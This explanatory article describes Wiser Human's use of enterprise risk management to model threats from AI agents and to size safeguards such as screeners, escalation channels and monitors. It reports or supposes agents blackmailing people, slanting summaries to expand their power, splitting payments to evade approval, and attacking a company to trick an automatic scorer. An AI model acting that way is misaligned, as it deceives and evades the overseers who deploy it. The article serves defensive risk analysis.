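# Seb Ben M'Barek and Wiser Human on using enterprise risk management for AI threat modelling

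## What Wiser Human proposes and the risk-management ideas behind it

Wiser Human is an AI safety organisation that Francesca Gomez and Seb Ben M'Barek founded in London in January 2025. It works on AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can plan, use other software and act for long stretches without a person watching. It proposes treating a capable agent roughly as a bank treats a trusted employee, who has access to valuable things but is still subject to checks. Banks and other large firms already manage such risks through enterprise risk management, a common procedure for every risk a firm faces, from fraud to failed computer systems. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment form, describes the organisation's first project as adapting insider-risk practices to steer AI systems away from harmful strategies such as blackmail and towards raising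 the problem with a human.

The founders' careers explain the choice of method. Gomez spent more than ten years in operational and technology risk, including as Head of Operational Risk at Tandem, a digital bank. Ben M'Barek has over 15 years of experience in software engineering and built risk-monitoring systems for financial institutions such as JP Morgan and HSBC, according to Wiser Human's funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund such projects.

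Most of the published detail comes from Gomez. She wrote the funding proposal and its later progress notes, and explained the analysis step by step in a short talk in March 2025, *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities* (Gomez, 2025). Wiser Human uses "we" in its recruitment form and in the profile published by Catalyze Impact, the incubator where it started. Ben M'Barek signed none of these texts alone, so his documented views are the ones in the joint texts, and any further views Gomez expresses are hers. In the joint texts, the founders argue that existing safety measures will probably be insufficient as AI systems gain autonomy, particularly if advanced models learn to subvert them, and that the remedy is layers of rigorously tested safeguards.

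### The risk cycle

Risk managers identify what could go wrong, assess how likely and how bad it is, treat the risks that are too large, monitor the result, and then start again. A widely recognised version of this cycle is *Risk management* (2018), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization, usually called ISO 31000. In ISO 31000, assessment includes listing the risks (identification), working out the size of each (analysis), and comparing that size with criteria the organisation set beforehand (evaluation). Setting the criteria beforehand matters because a manager who has already seen the numbers could choose criteria that make almost any risk look acceptable.

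The guidelines are deliberately general and apply to any type of risk in any sector. ISO does not allow firms to use them for certification. It confirmed the 2018 edition in 2023 and now has a third edition in draft.

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Wiser Human is interested only in the bad ones, so Gomez uses narrower terms. In her talk, a *hazard* is a condition or capability that could lead to harm. The nearest ISO term is "risk source", something that can give rise to risk alone or in combination with other things. She uses *harmful impact* for an outcome that the organisation wants to avoid, where ISO uses "consequence". ISO calls any measure that changes a risk a "control", but *safeguard* is clearer in this field because "AI control" is the name of a research programme.

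### One fraud, worked through

If a clerk in a bank's payments team can both add a new supplier to the system and release money to it, the clerk could invent a supplier and pay it. *Operational Risk* (2019), guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), classes this as internal fraud, a category that covers directors, current and former employees, and outside parties the bank has engaged. The figures below are invented for illustration.

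*Likelihood* is the chance that the fraud happens. Suppose the bank's risk team puts it at 5% a year. ISO uses the word broadly, so the team may base its estimate on measurement or judgement and express it as a number or in words. Estimating likelihood is easier for a bank because staff have stolen from banks before. The OCC suggests that managers compare current fraud losses with loss history or industry data.

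*Impact* is how bad the consequence would be. The stolen sum might be £200,000, but the OCC warns that fraud typically costs more than the direct loss, because the bank also pays for the investigation, lost working time and perhaps lawyers. The total might be about £250,000.

*Risk tolerance* is the highest likelihood of a given harm that the organisation will accept. Say that management will accept a 1% chance a year of a fraud this size. The risk stands at 5%, so it needs treatment. The bank now requires a second employee to approve every payment to a new supplier, and the risk team estimates that this will stop nine attempts in ten. The risk that remains once safeguards are in place is the *residual risk*:

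5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5% a year

That is within the tolerance. The expected yearly loss also falls, from £12,500 to £1,250, but the tolerance in this example applies to the likelihood of the fraud, not the average loss. The distinction matters for very large harms, because the directors may refuse to run the risk of a disaster that would ruin the bank once in ten thousand years, even if the average yearly loss may look small.

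The team then writes all this into a *risk register*, a table that records each risk with its likelihood, impact, safeguards, residual risk and owner. The entry for the clerk might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Clerk pays an invented supplier |
| Likelihood before safeguards | 5% a year |
| Impact | About £250,000 |
| Tolerance | 1% a year |
| Safeguards | Second approval of payments to new suppliers; monthly review of the supplier list |
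| Residual risk | 0.5% a year |
| Owner | Head of payments |

The owner is the person who answers for the risk if it grows. The residual risk depends on the weakest number in the table, the assumption that second approval stops 90% of attempts. If the true figure is 70%, the residual risk is 1.5% and the bank is over its limit without knowing it. ISO's definition of a control comes with a warning that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Much of Wiser Human's later work concerns this gap between a safeguard's assumed and actual effect.

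### Preventing, detecting, and who counts as an insider

Second approval is a *preventive safeguard*, which makes a harmful act less likely to be attempted or harder to carry out. The OCC's examples include background checks, separation of duties and compulsory two-week holidays. The monthly review of the supplier list is a *detective safeguard*, which reveals a harmful act during or after the attempt. Other detective safeguards on the OCC's list are reports of unusual transactions, monitoring of how staff use their system access, and whistleblower hotlines.

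A bank needs both because people find ways round prevention. If the clerk and the second approver agree to split the money, the approval step won't stop them. The OCC gives such collusion as a reason for having detective safeguards even where governance is strong. The monthly review might then find the false supplier. That would be too late to stop the first payment, but fraud schemes can run for months or years, so catching one after four weeks limits the damage.

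The line between preventive and detective safeguards is not always clear. The OCC describes detective measures as working after the fraud has occurred and classes real-time transaction analysis as preventive, presumably because it can stop a payment before the money leaves. Gomez, in the progress notes for Wiser Human, classes monitoring as detective. The label matters little as long as the analyst knows when a safeguard acts and whether that is early enough.

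The clerk's fraud is an example of *insider risk*, the risk that someone with authorised access uses it to cause harm, deliberately or not. A colleague who carelessly pays a forged invoice is another example. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London security think tank, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, a blog post from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, takes the wider view that insider threats do not require malicious intent, and that an AI system with excessive permissions and poor oversight can cause a catastrophe without a motive. The wider definition is more useful for AI because a risk analyst can apply it without first deciding whether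 a language model has intentions.

Martin and Mercer published their commentary in January 2025, the month Wiser Human began, and reached a similar starting point from personnel security. They argue that some of the approaches practitioners use on human insiders also apply to AI. *How personnel security can inform the new world of AI insider risk*, their later peer-reviewed article, adds that AI experts and personnel-security practitioners will have to work together, and that no meaningful analysis of the overlap yet existed. Their support makes the analogy with employees more credible, but it isn't evidence that any particular safeguard works on an agent. They also claim only that some approaches apply. Separation of duties, for example, carries over to software fairly directly, while an exit interview does not. According to the ISACA post, firms built their security programmes around people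 who keep fairly predictable hours, work in known roles and can explain what they did.

### From the clerk to the agent

Suppose the bank now gives the clerk's job to an AI agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes such a system as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows so that it can pursue loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. The agent can read invoices, enter suppliers and release money, the same access that made the clerk a risk.

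An AI agent that handles invoices could go wrong in several ways that call for different responses. It might misread an invoice, which is an ordinary error. A criminal might trick it with a forged one, in which case the harmful purpose is the criminal's. Wiser Human's main concern is *agentic misalignment*, meaning harmful action that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of a goal, against the wishes of those who deployed it. For example, an agent told to clear every invoice by the end of the month might split a large payment that requires approval into small ones that don't. Lynch and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic used the term as the title of a 2025 study, and Wiser Human later used the study's blackmail scenario in its own tests.

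One response is to train models until they no longer choose such actions. *AI control* is research on keeping AI systems from causing harm even if that training fails and they are misaligned. Catalyze Impact's profile of Luthien, another organisation in the same programme, states the underlying assumption that models may act adversarially. Similarly, a fraud team may want a second signature without believing that the clerk is a thief. Researchers test AI control safeguards in control evaluations, which the AI safety group Redwood Research introduced. In these evaluations, a "blue team" designs the safeguards and an opposing team has a model try to defeat them.

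### What the founders set out to build

Wiser Human saw that those evaluations lacked a prior step in which somebody decides which threats deserve a blue team's time. So in early 2025 it set out to build a repeatable method, with software to run it, that would take a description of how an organisation uses an agent and return threat models, existing safeguards, and gaps.

A threat model describes how harm could come about. Wiser Human planned to derive it from the agent's level of autonomy, its "action surfaces" (the places where it can act, such as email or the payment system), its access to tools, its affordances (what its surroundings let it do in practice), its capabilities, its propensities (behavioural tendencies) and the scale of its deployment. The propensity that most worries the founders is scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. Most items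 on the list have a counterpart in the clerk's case, but scale does not, because a thousand clerks are different people and a thousand copies of one agent may all share the same fault.

Next, for each threat, the method would list existing safeguards, such as the mitigations published by OWASP, a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. It would assess how effective each one is, where it is weak and how easily an agent could subvert it. Any gaps would be listed and passed to blue teams as candidates for new work. Gomez's March talk shows the intended reasoning on one case, from hazards to the strength a new safeguard would need. Later in 2025 she changed the order of work to put experiments first.

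The proposal named two likely causes of failure. One was that no single method would prove effective for all uses of agents, with systems of several agents and highly open-ended environments as the hard cases. This worry is serious because the method needs something like a clerk's job description as its input, and an agent that works across many domains has no short description from which an analyst could list the hazards. Some agents can also create sub-agents for parts of a task, according to the Australian guidance, and a description of the original agent may not cover them. ISO avoids the problem by keeping its guidelines general and leaving each organisation to adapt them, but this means they don't specify which safeguard to buy. Wiser Human wanted a method general enough to repeat anywhere and specific enough to identify the missing safeguard, and those two aims are in tension.

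The other likely cause of failure was that AI safety researchers might not use the method. Banks have less of this problem because the OCC addresses its fraud principles to every bank it supervises and to its own examiners. Wiser Human had no such authority behind it and planned to attract users with a research paper, open-source code, a post on the forum LessWrong and, according to the Catalyze profile, demonstrations for senior risk leaders of models subverting safeguards that policymakers and laboratories rely on. The minimum funding would pay for the method but limit work on the software to run it, and researchers are less likely to take up a procedure they must carry out by hand. If the project failed, the founders expected that gaps in safeguards would go unnoticed more often, especially where agents have high autonomy or work in groups, and that researchers would develop new control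 protocols more slowly.

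## Working from hazards to a required safeguard

In her March 2025 talk, Gomez applied the method to an AI system that assesses new software before a company releases it. The system gathers security tests, evaluation results and other data, writes a summary, and recommends whether to deploy, and a person then decides. The only figure Gomez mentioned is a risk tolerance of less than 1%, so the other numbers in the worked example are illustrative.

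### From hazards to a scenario

The analyst starts by listing hazards. For the software assessor, these might include its skill at persuasive writing, its awareness that some releases affect its own position, and its direct contact with the person who decides.

Harmful impacts go on a separate list. Each has an "impact domain", the terms in which the organisation measures the harm and decides how much of it to accept. Money is a reasonable measure when a bad release takes a website down, but it works less well when a release gives an AI system more power than anyone intended. The analyst would probably need a cruder scale for that kind of harm.

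A threat scenario combines the two lists. In Gomez's example, the AI combines self-awareness, persuasion and access to a human decision-maker to manipulate the deployment decision and expand its power. Suppose testing has found a serious fault in the new software, which would give the assessor wider access to the company's systems. The assessor plays down the fault, and the manager approves the release.

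An analyst can check whether such a scenario is complete against guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) builds each risk description from an asset, a threat to it, a weakness that makes the threat possible, and the likely consequence. The weakness here is that the manager relies on the summary and doesn't read the test results. An analyst who listed only the agent's traits could miss this weakness, because it is part of the company's procedure.

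The tolerance is under 1%, but Gomez does not say whether this means 1% of assessments, 1% a year or 1% over the system's lifetime. The difference is large for a system that may assess thousands of releases. This section first treats the tolerance as a share of assessments.

### Estimating the likelihood

To estimate the risk, the analyst asks which steps must all happen for the harm to occur and gives each one a likelihood. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this way of breaking up a disaster to the Reactor Safety Study, which US nuclear regulators published in 1975. The manipulated release might need four steps:

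| | Step | Chance, given the steps above it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The release would extend the agent's power, and the agent recognises this | 0.2 |
| B | The agent slants the summary | 0.5 |
| C | The slant is subtle enough to escape notice | 0.6 |
| D | The manager approves a release that an honest summary would have stopped | 0.5 |

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3% of assessments

Multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

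P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The last row should measure how often the manager gives approval when faced with skilful persuasion, because the scenario depends on that. If the analyst instead used how often, across all assessments, the manager approves something that should have been stopped, the figure might be 2%, since most summaries are honest. Putting 0.02 in the last row would bring the total down to 0.12%, well within the tolerance, and the company would conclude that it needs no new safeguard.

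Steps can also depend on each other through a shared cause. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified because the capabilities of language models tend to rise together. In their example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Likewise, an agent that can work out what a release means for its own power is probably better than average at hiding a slant.

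The analyst may not know whether the agent is the one in the table or a more capable one for which every step is 1.5 times as likely. For the more capable agent, the chances are 0.3, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.75, and the risk is 15.2%. If the two agents are equally likely, the average risk is 9.1%. An analyst who averages each step first and then multiplies gets only 7.3%. This method understates the risk because an agent that has got past step A is more likely to be the more capable one, so the estimates for the later steps should rise.

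Gomez says that setting the likelihoods is not an exact science. She suggests using capability evaluations, experiments and expert judgement, and these suit different steps. A test of persuasive writing could help estimate C and perhaps D, but it would reveal little about B, which concerns what the agent does when it has the choice. Jackson and colleagues similarly consider benchmarks more useful for showing that a capability exists than for showing how likely it is to be used.

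An analyst who has to rely on experts can ask them to state their uncertainty. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the bounds. They also tested one of their reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with a long record of real attacks. An expert estimating how often an agent would slant a summary has much less evidence to use.

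The analyst also has to judge how many steps to use. According to Murray and colleagues, finer steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most, but they can miss routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Extra steps can also make the estimated risk too low. If the analyst added the step "the manager fails to spot the problem" with a probability of 0.7, the risk would fall to 2.1%, even though C and D already cover that possibility. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that repeat an earlier reason for failure, to avoid counting it twice.

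Even a well-built chain covers only one route to the harm. The agent might instead leave a failed test out of the summary, which takes no persuasion. The 3% is therefore best read as a lower bound on the risk. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound, since any model covers only some of the possible scenarios.

### How much the safeguard must catch

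At 3%, the risk is three times the tolerance, so the analyst looks for existing safeguards. Gomez considers mitigations from information security, checks that companies already use when people do the same job, and classifiers built to stop misuse of AI. She finds nothing that would materially reduce this threat. Training the people who read the summaries to recognise persuasion might help a little. If training cut the probability of the last step from 0.5 to 0.4, for instance, the risk would still be 2.4%.

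That leaves a new safeguard, which in this case would screen summaries before the manager sees them and divert suspicious ones. Gomez calculates backwards from the tolerance to find how effective it has to be:

required catch rate = 1 − (tolerance ÷ current risk) = 1 − (1% ÷ 3%) = 66.7%

The screener must therefore catch more than two thirds of the harmful summaries. With the training in place, it would have to catch more than 58.3%, so even a weak existing safeguard makes the new one easier to build.

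This is the most useful step in the talk because it gives a team designing a control evaluation a pass mark before it sees any results. But any error in the step estimates carries through to the pass mark. The more capable agent, with a risk of 15.2%, requires a catch rate of 93.4%. The screener could then miss only about one harmful summary in 15, compared with one in three under the first set of estimates. A careful analyst would give the evaluation team both catch rates, and would probably design for the higher one unless better evidence ruled it out.

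The company may find that no screener reaches 93.4%. The talk doesn't cover that case, but NIST gives a sequence for risks that mitigation alone cannot bring within tolerance. The organisation can share the risk, for example through insurance, though a payout would not take back power from an AI system. It can also ask senior managers to revisit the tolerance. That option needs the most scrutiny, because it defeats the purpose of setting the limit in advance. If the organisation still can't treat the risk at a reasonable cost, it must avoid the risk, which may mean redesigning the system. Here, the company could have the AI collect the test results and a person write the recommendation.

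### Counting the false alarms

A screener that diverted every summary would catch all the harmful ones but would be useless, so Gomez adds two measures. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless summaries that the screener diverts. *Precision* is the share of diverted summaries that are harmful.

Suppose the system writes 10,000 summaries and 3% are harmful, in the sense that they would lead the manager to approve a release that ought to be stopped. (On this definition a clumsy attempt at manipulation counts as harmless, though the company would certainly want to know about it.) The screener catches 80% of the harmful summaries and wrongly diverts 5% of the rest:

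| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Let through | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Precision is 240 ÷ 725, or about a third. If each review takes half an hour, the company spends about 360 hours on reviews, mostly of harmless summaries. Gomez wants analysts to weigh such overheads, and any loss of usefulness, against the safety benefit. The pass mark helps them compare settings. A stricter setting that catches 70% of harmful summaries and wrongly diverts only 1% of harmless ones would let 90 harmful summaries through, still under 1% of the total, and would send only 307 summaries to review.

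The calculation also assumes that a diverted summary does no harm, but a reviewer still has to read it, and its author may be persuasive. If the screener catches 80% of slanted summaries and reviewers recognise the slant in 80% of those, the combined catch rate is 64% and 1.08% of summaries still do harm, which is over the system's limit even though the screener passed its test.

Whether the 60 harmful summaries are acceptable depends on how the company defines its tolerance. They are 0.6% of the total, which is within a limit of 1% of assessments, but they mean 60 manipulated releases. If the company meant a less than 1% chance of even one such release in 10,000 assessments, the screener could miss only about one harmful summary in 30,000. This figure assumes that the assessments are independent, which may not be true if they come from copies of one agent with a shared fault. The second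 definition seems closer to what a risk manager would want for a harm that could grow or prove hard to reverse.

The company can avoid some of the false alarms if it knows when manipulation is likely. In the progress notes to Wiser Human's funding proposal, *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems*, Gomez reports that the draft method had ignored triggers. Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment persuaded her to include them, because the agents in it behaved harmfully only when they faced a conflict of goals or a threat to their autonomy. In the deployment example, all 300 harmful summaries come from the 2,000 assessments in which step A occurs. If the company could identify those assessments and screen only them, false alarms would fall from 485 to 85 and precision would rise to about 74%. If it were wrong about the triggers, some harmful summaries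 would not be screened at all.

### The entry in the risk register

The row below is a reconstruction of how the talk's result might look in a risk register, since the talk does not present one. The row draws on the template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), which also has columns for the cost of the response and the current status of the risk.

| Risk | Likelihood now | Impact | Tolerance | Safeguard | Residual risk | Owner | Status |
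|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessor slants a summary; manager approves an unsafe release that extends the AI's power | 3% of assessments | High; no cost estimate | Under 1% | Screen summaries and review those diverted; must catch over 66.7%, target 80% | 0.6% if target met | Head of software releases | Screener untested |

The row shows that the residual figure depends on a test nobody has run, but it doesn't show that the same screener would leave a 3% risk if the true risk were 15.2%. NIST suggests keeping a fuller record of assumptions and supporting detail behind each entry. The table of steps and the higher estimate belong in that record.

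The impact column is the weakest because it gives only a rating of "high". In NIST's scheme, likelihood and impact together give the exposure, which a firm uses to decide the order in which it deals with its risks. From this rating, the company can tell that the risk exceeds its own tolerance but can't easily rank it against a data breach or a fraud.

### Gomez's earlier Monte Carlo model

The talk was Gomez's second attempt to quantify this kind of risk. In 2024, in a four-week project for BlueDot's AI alignment course, she studied a much larger harm, people losing control of AI systems. *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control* uses a technique common in other industries. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results instead of a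 single figure.

Her model compares what an AI system could do with what holds it back. Each dangerous capability has a probability range and a weight between 0 and 1 for its importance, so that a capability for self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself) can count for more than persuasion. The weighted sum is the capability score, D. Protective measures, which she expressed as claims about why a model will not do harm, produce a protection score, R, in the same way. An S-shaped curve then turns the gap between the scores into a probability. A reconstruction from her definitions gives:

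risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

Here T is a threshold that sets how far capabilities must outrun protections before the risk climbs, and k sets how steeply it climbs. When D − R equals T, the risk is exactly 50%. The model ran this calculation 10,000 times for each of two scenarios:

| Scenario | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and protections as of 2024 | 1.76 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.46 × 10⁻⁷ |
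| Greater capabilities, same protections | 0.012 | 0.145 | 0.809 |

The first median is about 1 in 60 million and the second is about 1 in 7. They are historical illustrations, not estimates of the risk today. Gomez took the capability ranges from Google DeepMind's published evaluations of its own models, but she chose the protection ranges and all the weights herself. For the second scenario, she raised the capability ranges.

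The first result is also extremely sensitive to k. With everything else fixed, halving k raises that median from 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 8,000 times higher, because halving k at the bottom of the curve roughly takes the square root of the probability. The second median only doubles, to about 0.29. No observation determines what k should be. Running the simulation more times would not reveal this sensitivity, because k stays the same in every run and the spread reflects only the uncertainty in the scores. This weakens Gomez's comparison of the first scenario with accepted disaster rates in nuclear power and aviation, which found that loss of control was the smaller risk.

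The threshold, T, causes a different problem. Gomez meant it to represent different tolerances for risk, but raising it lowers the model's estimated probability, so a company willing to accept more danger would appear to face less. In her talk, she corrects this by estimating the likelihood first and then comparing it with a separate tolerance.

Gomez called the subjective inputs the model's biggest weakness and suggested replacing them with expert estimates and measured data. She also thought the model's relationships were too simple, because it subtracts total protection from total capability without matching each protective measure to the capability it counters. Strong network security could therefore offset a talent for persuasion, even though it does nothing to stop persuasion. The chain of steps in the talk handles this better because the analyst has to say where in the sequence a safeguard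 acts.

One advantage of the simulation was that users had to give a range for every input. Gomez hoped that people who disagree about catastrophic risk could use it to find out which input they disagree about. The talk mentions a probability range but not how to calculate one. Murray and colleagues combine the two approaches for AI-assisted cyberattacks by running a Monte Carlo simulation over a sequence of attack steps, using a range from experts for each step.

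Gomez's remaining criticism of her model was that probability alone does not show how much a risk matters. The model has no term for impact, so she proposed adding measures such as deaths, financial loss, how long a disaster would last and whether anyone could contain it. The calculations in her talk and her simulation both end with a likelihood. Murray and colleagues multiply how often an attack begins by its chance of success and the damage it would do, so they can calculate the chance that a year's losses exceed a given sum.

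## Choosing preventive and detective safeguards

Wiser Human first planned to choose safeguards by analysing agents on paper. Gomez changed the plan in 2025 because she thought Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment had revealed two faults in the draft method. The draft ignored what triggers harmful behaviour, and it recommended safeguards without testing whether they worked on an agent. Her new plan, described in Wiser Human's progress notes, was to design some preventive safeguards, test them on the scenario from Anthropic's study, and then write up the general method.

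Gomez's summary of the two triggers, goal conflicts and threats to autonomy, agrees with *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a briefing on the study by the law firm DLA Piper. According to the briefing, either trigger was enough to cause harmful behaviour, and the models acted ethically once the researchers removed both. The briefing also says the models consistently chose harm when they had no ethical option, which matters for choosing safeguards. Gomez's claim that only these triggers led to harmful behaviour holds for the situations Anthropic built, but those experiments can't rule out other triggers elsewhere.

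### Two ideas from insider-risk management

Wiser Human based its safeguards on two ideas about why trusted people do harm. One is the *critical pathway*, in which stressors such as debt, a grievance or an impossible deadline push a person towards harm in stages, giving an employer chances to step in. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, quotes US government guidance that similarly describes insiders "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act".

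The other idea, *situational crime prevention*, is to change the setting so that an offence is harder, riskier or less rewarding for anyone tempted to commit it. The bank's second approval does this, because a dishonest clerk has to find a partner and share the money.

Both ideas apply to the invoice agent that splits a large payment to avoid approval. The stressor is the clash between its month-end target and the approval rule. Following the critical pathway, the bank could relieve that pressure early by adding an escalation channel for the agent to send the invoice to the head of payments, who then takes it off the month's target. The bank could also use situational crime prevention to make the split less attractive, for example with a regular reminder that splitting payments breaks bank policy and that staff check for it.

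| Safeguard | Type | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation channel | Preventive | When the task and the rule clash | Gives the agent an acceptable way out |
| Compliance reminder | Preventive | Before the agent chooses | Makes splitting look riskier |
| Monitor that flags several payments just under the limit | Detective | During or after the split | Lets staff stop or reverse the payments |

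In their joint LessWrong summary of the project, Gomez and Ben M'Barek compare the escalation channel to the grievance channels that firms provide for employees. Wiser Human wants the safe alternative to be "instrumentally useful", meaning that it should help the agent reach its goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent earns 10 points for a cleared invoice and none for a missed one, and splitting a payment works 90% of the time. Splitting is then worth 9 points on average, so an escalation worth 10 points is more attractive, but one worth 5 is not. If reminders and checks cut the chance that splitting works to 40%, splitting is worth only 4 points, and the 5-point escalation becomes the better choice.

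Language models may not weigh their options like this, but the example shows how the two preventive safeguards can support each other. If every escalation earns 10 points, though, the agent has a reason to escalate any invoice that looks difficult, and staff end up doing its work.

Some independent evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings affect its choices. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested leading language models on a task adapted from research on human decisions. This sensitivity helps Wiser Human's case, but it also means that a criminal or a badly worded instruction could steer an agent the wrong way.

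### The blackmail test

Wiser Human tested five types of preventive safeguard on ten models, using the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's study, in which an agent in a simulated company can resort to blackmail when its goals or position are threatened. Gomez reports 66,600 trials in total. The best safeguard cut the blackmail rate across all the models from 38.7% to 0.85%. Escalation channels and compliance cues steered agents towards safe actions without retraining, and the key findings held for all ten models.

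A fall from 38.7% to 0.85% means the safeguard prevented about 98% of the blackmail. That is well above both catch rates calculated for the software assessor, but the test did not directly measure slanted summaries. A team would have to build that situation and rerun the test before using the result there.

The 0.85% is also an average across ten models, and a company usually deploys one. If each model had the same number of trials and all the remaining blackmail came from one model, that model's rate would be 8.5%. Gomez reports that the test revealed new failure modes and biases that could be detected only by comparing models or altered versions of the scenario. An analyst should therefore look up the rate for the model being deployed before using the average.

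Anthropic designed the scenario to provoke harmful behaviour, so the 38.7% isn't an estimate of how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use either. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models that misbehave in controlled adversarial tests won't necessarily do so once deployed. To estimate a yearly risk, the analyst would also need to know how often the triggering situation arises, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

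A single scenario also leaves out whole kinds of conflict. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) criticises Anthropic's study for testing only whether agents would harm people who were defending legitimate company interests. The paper's own experiments cover cases where the company's interest conflicts with the law. An escalation channel might be useless there, because the manager who receives a report of fraud could be the person who wants it hidden. A bank would still want this risk in its register, even though an agent that helps its employer hide a fraud isn't, strictly speaking, misaligned with the people who deployed it.

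### Adding a monitor

The founders offer these safeguards as one layer among several. They use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Preventing most harmful acts also leaves fewer for a monitor to catch, which they present as the main benefit of the cheap first layer.

The table below follows 10,000 situations like the one in the blackmail test. The rates before and after prevention come from that test, but the monitor's catch rates are invented.

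| Safeguards | Harmful acts that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,870 |
| Monitor alone, catching 90% | 387 |
| Prevention alone | 85 |
| Prevention, then a monitor that catches 90% of the rest | 8 or 9 |
| Prevention, then a monitor that catches 50% of the rest | 42 or 43 |

Like the later steps in the software assessor's chain, the monitor's miss rate must be conditional, here on prevention having failed to stop the act. The monitor's ordinary miss rate is the right figure only if the two layers fail independently, and they may not. The 85 remaining acts come from cases in which neither a safe alternative nor a reminder was enough, and these acts may also be harder to catch. For example, a more capable model might be better both at seeing that a reminder is an empty threat and at hiding what it does next. The acts could also be easier to catch, since an agent that ignores a reminder might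 act openly.

The monitor's catch rate can determine whether a system is acceptable. If the company tolerates 10 harmful acts in 10,000 situations, the monitor must catch at least 75 of the 85 remaining acts, or about 88%. A monitor that catches 90% meets this requirement, while one that catches 50% falls far short.

The evaluation team should therefore test the monitor on harmful acts that have got past prevention. This is slow, because at a rate of 0.85% the team needs about 10,000 trials to collect 85 examples. Even if the monitor catches 90% of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 82% to 95%, so the team would need more examples to be confident that it passes.

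### What carries over from employees

Unlike these calculations, the choice of safeguards depends on whether an agent resembles an employee. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a fuller version of their argument for RUSI, Martin and Mercer (2025) compare human and AI insiders one characteristic at a time. They think three principles of personnel security carry over to AI: preventing harm is better than catching it afterwards, insiders adapt to defences, and no single measure is enough. Several practices also have rough equivalents. A firm can evaluate a model before giving it access, much as it vets a job applicant, and then monitor its behaviour.

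Other practices transfer less well. A model has no criminal record, debts or employment history to check, and it's unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold it accountable. Specialists still struggle to find reliable early warnings of disaffection in people, and Martin and Mercer think it even harder to know what to look for in a language model. This particularly weakens the critical pathway, because an employer can't easily intervene partway along a path whose stages it can't recognise. An AI agent may also go from pressure to harm within one task, without the weeks of odd behaviour that a colleague might notice. However, firms can put a model through the same stressful situation thousands of times before deploying it, as Wiser Human did in its experiment.

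It is less clear how deterrence applies to AI systems. Employers deter human insiders by making them believe they would be caught. Martin and Mercer apply the idea mainly to outsiders who might insert or manipulate an AI system, not to the system itself. Wiser Human addresses its compliance cues to the agent. The blackmail test suggests that such cues can work, but they might change a model's output by resembling text about obedient employees rather than by making the model fear punishment. If so, their effect could depend heavily on the wording and the model.

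Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the potential insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people, because both have authorised access and can act against the organisation's wishes. These similarities justify checks on what an agent can reach and do, but they don't show that the same pressures lead people and models to misbehave. In line with this, Pistillo and colleagues want government agencies to test models in realistic conditions, monitor them continuously and strengthen control measures as weaknesses appear. They list early engagement with people on a harmful path as one measure used for human staff, but give no direct equivalent for AI.

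Martin and Mercer admit that many practices in personnel security, the discipline being borrowed from, have only limited evidence behind them. A safeguard that banks have used for decades may therefore have little evidence that it works even on people, which is a good reason for Gomez's decision to test first.

### Agents that want to finish the task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that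 they could trick it into passing them.

A model of stressors partly explains this. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and METR thinks this drove them to search widely. An impossible task resembles the unreachable sales target that tempts an employee to falsify figures. A channel for reporting broken tasks might have helped, provided that a report counted as a good result, but nobody has shown that it would have worked on these agents.

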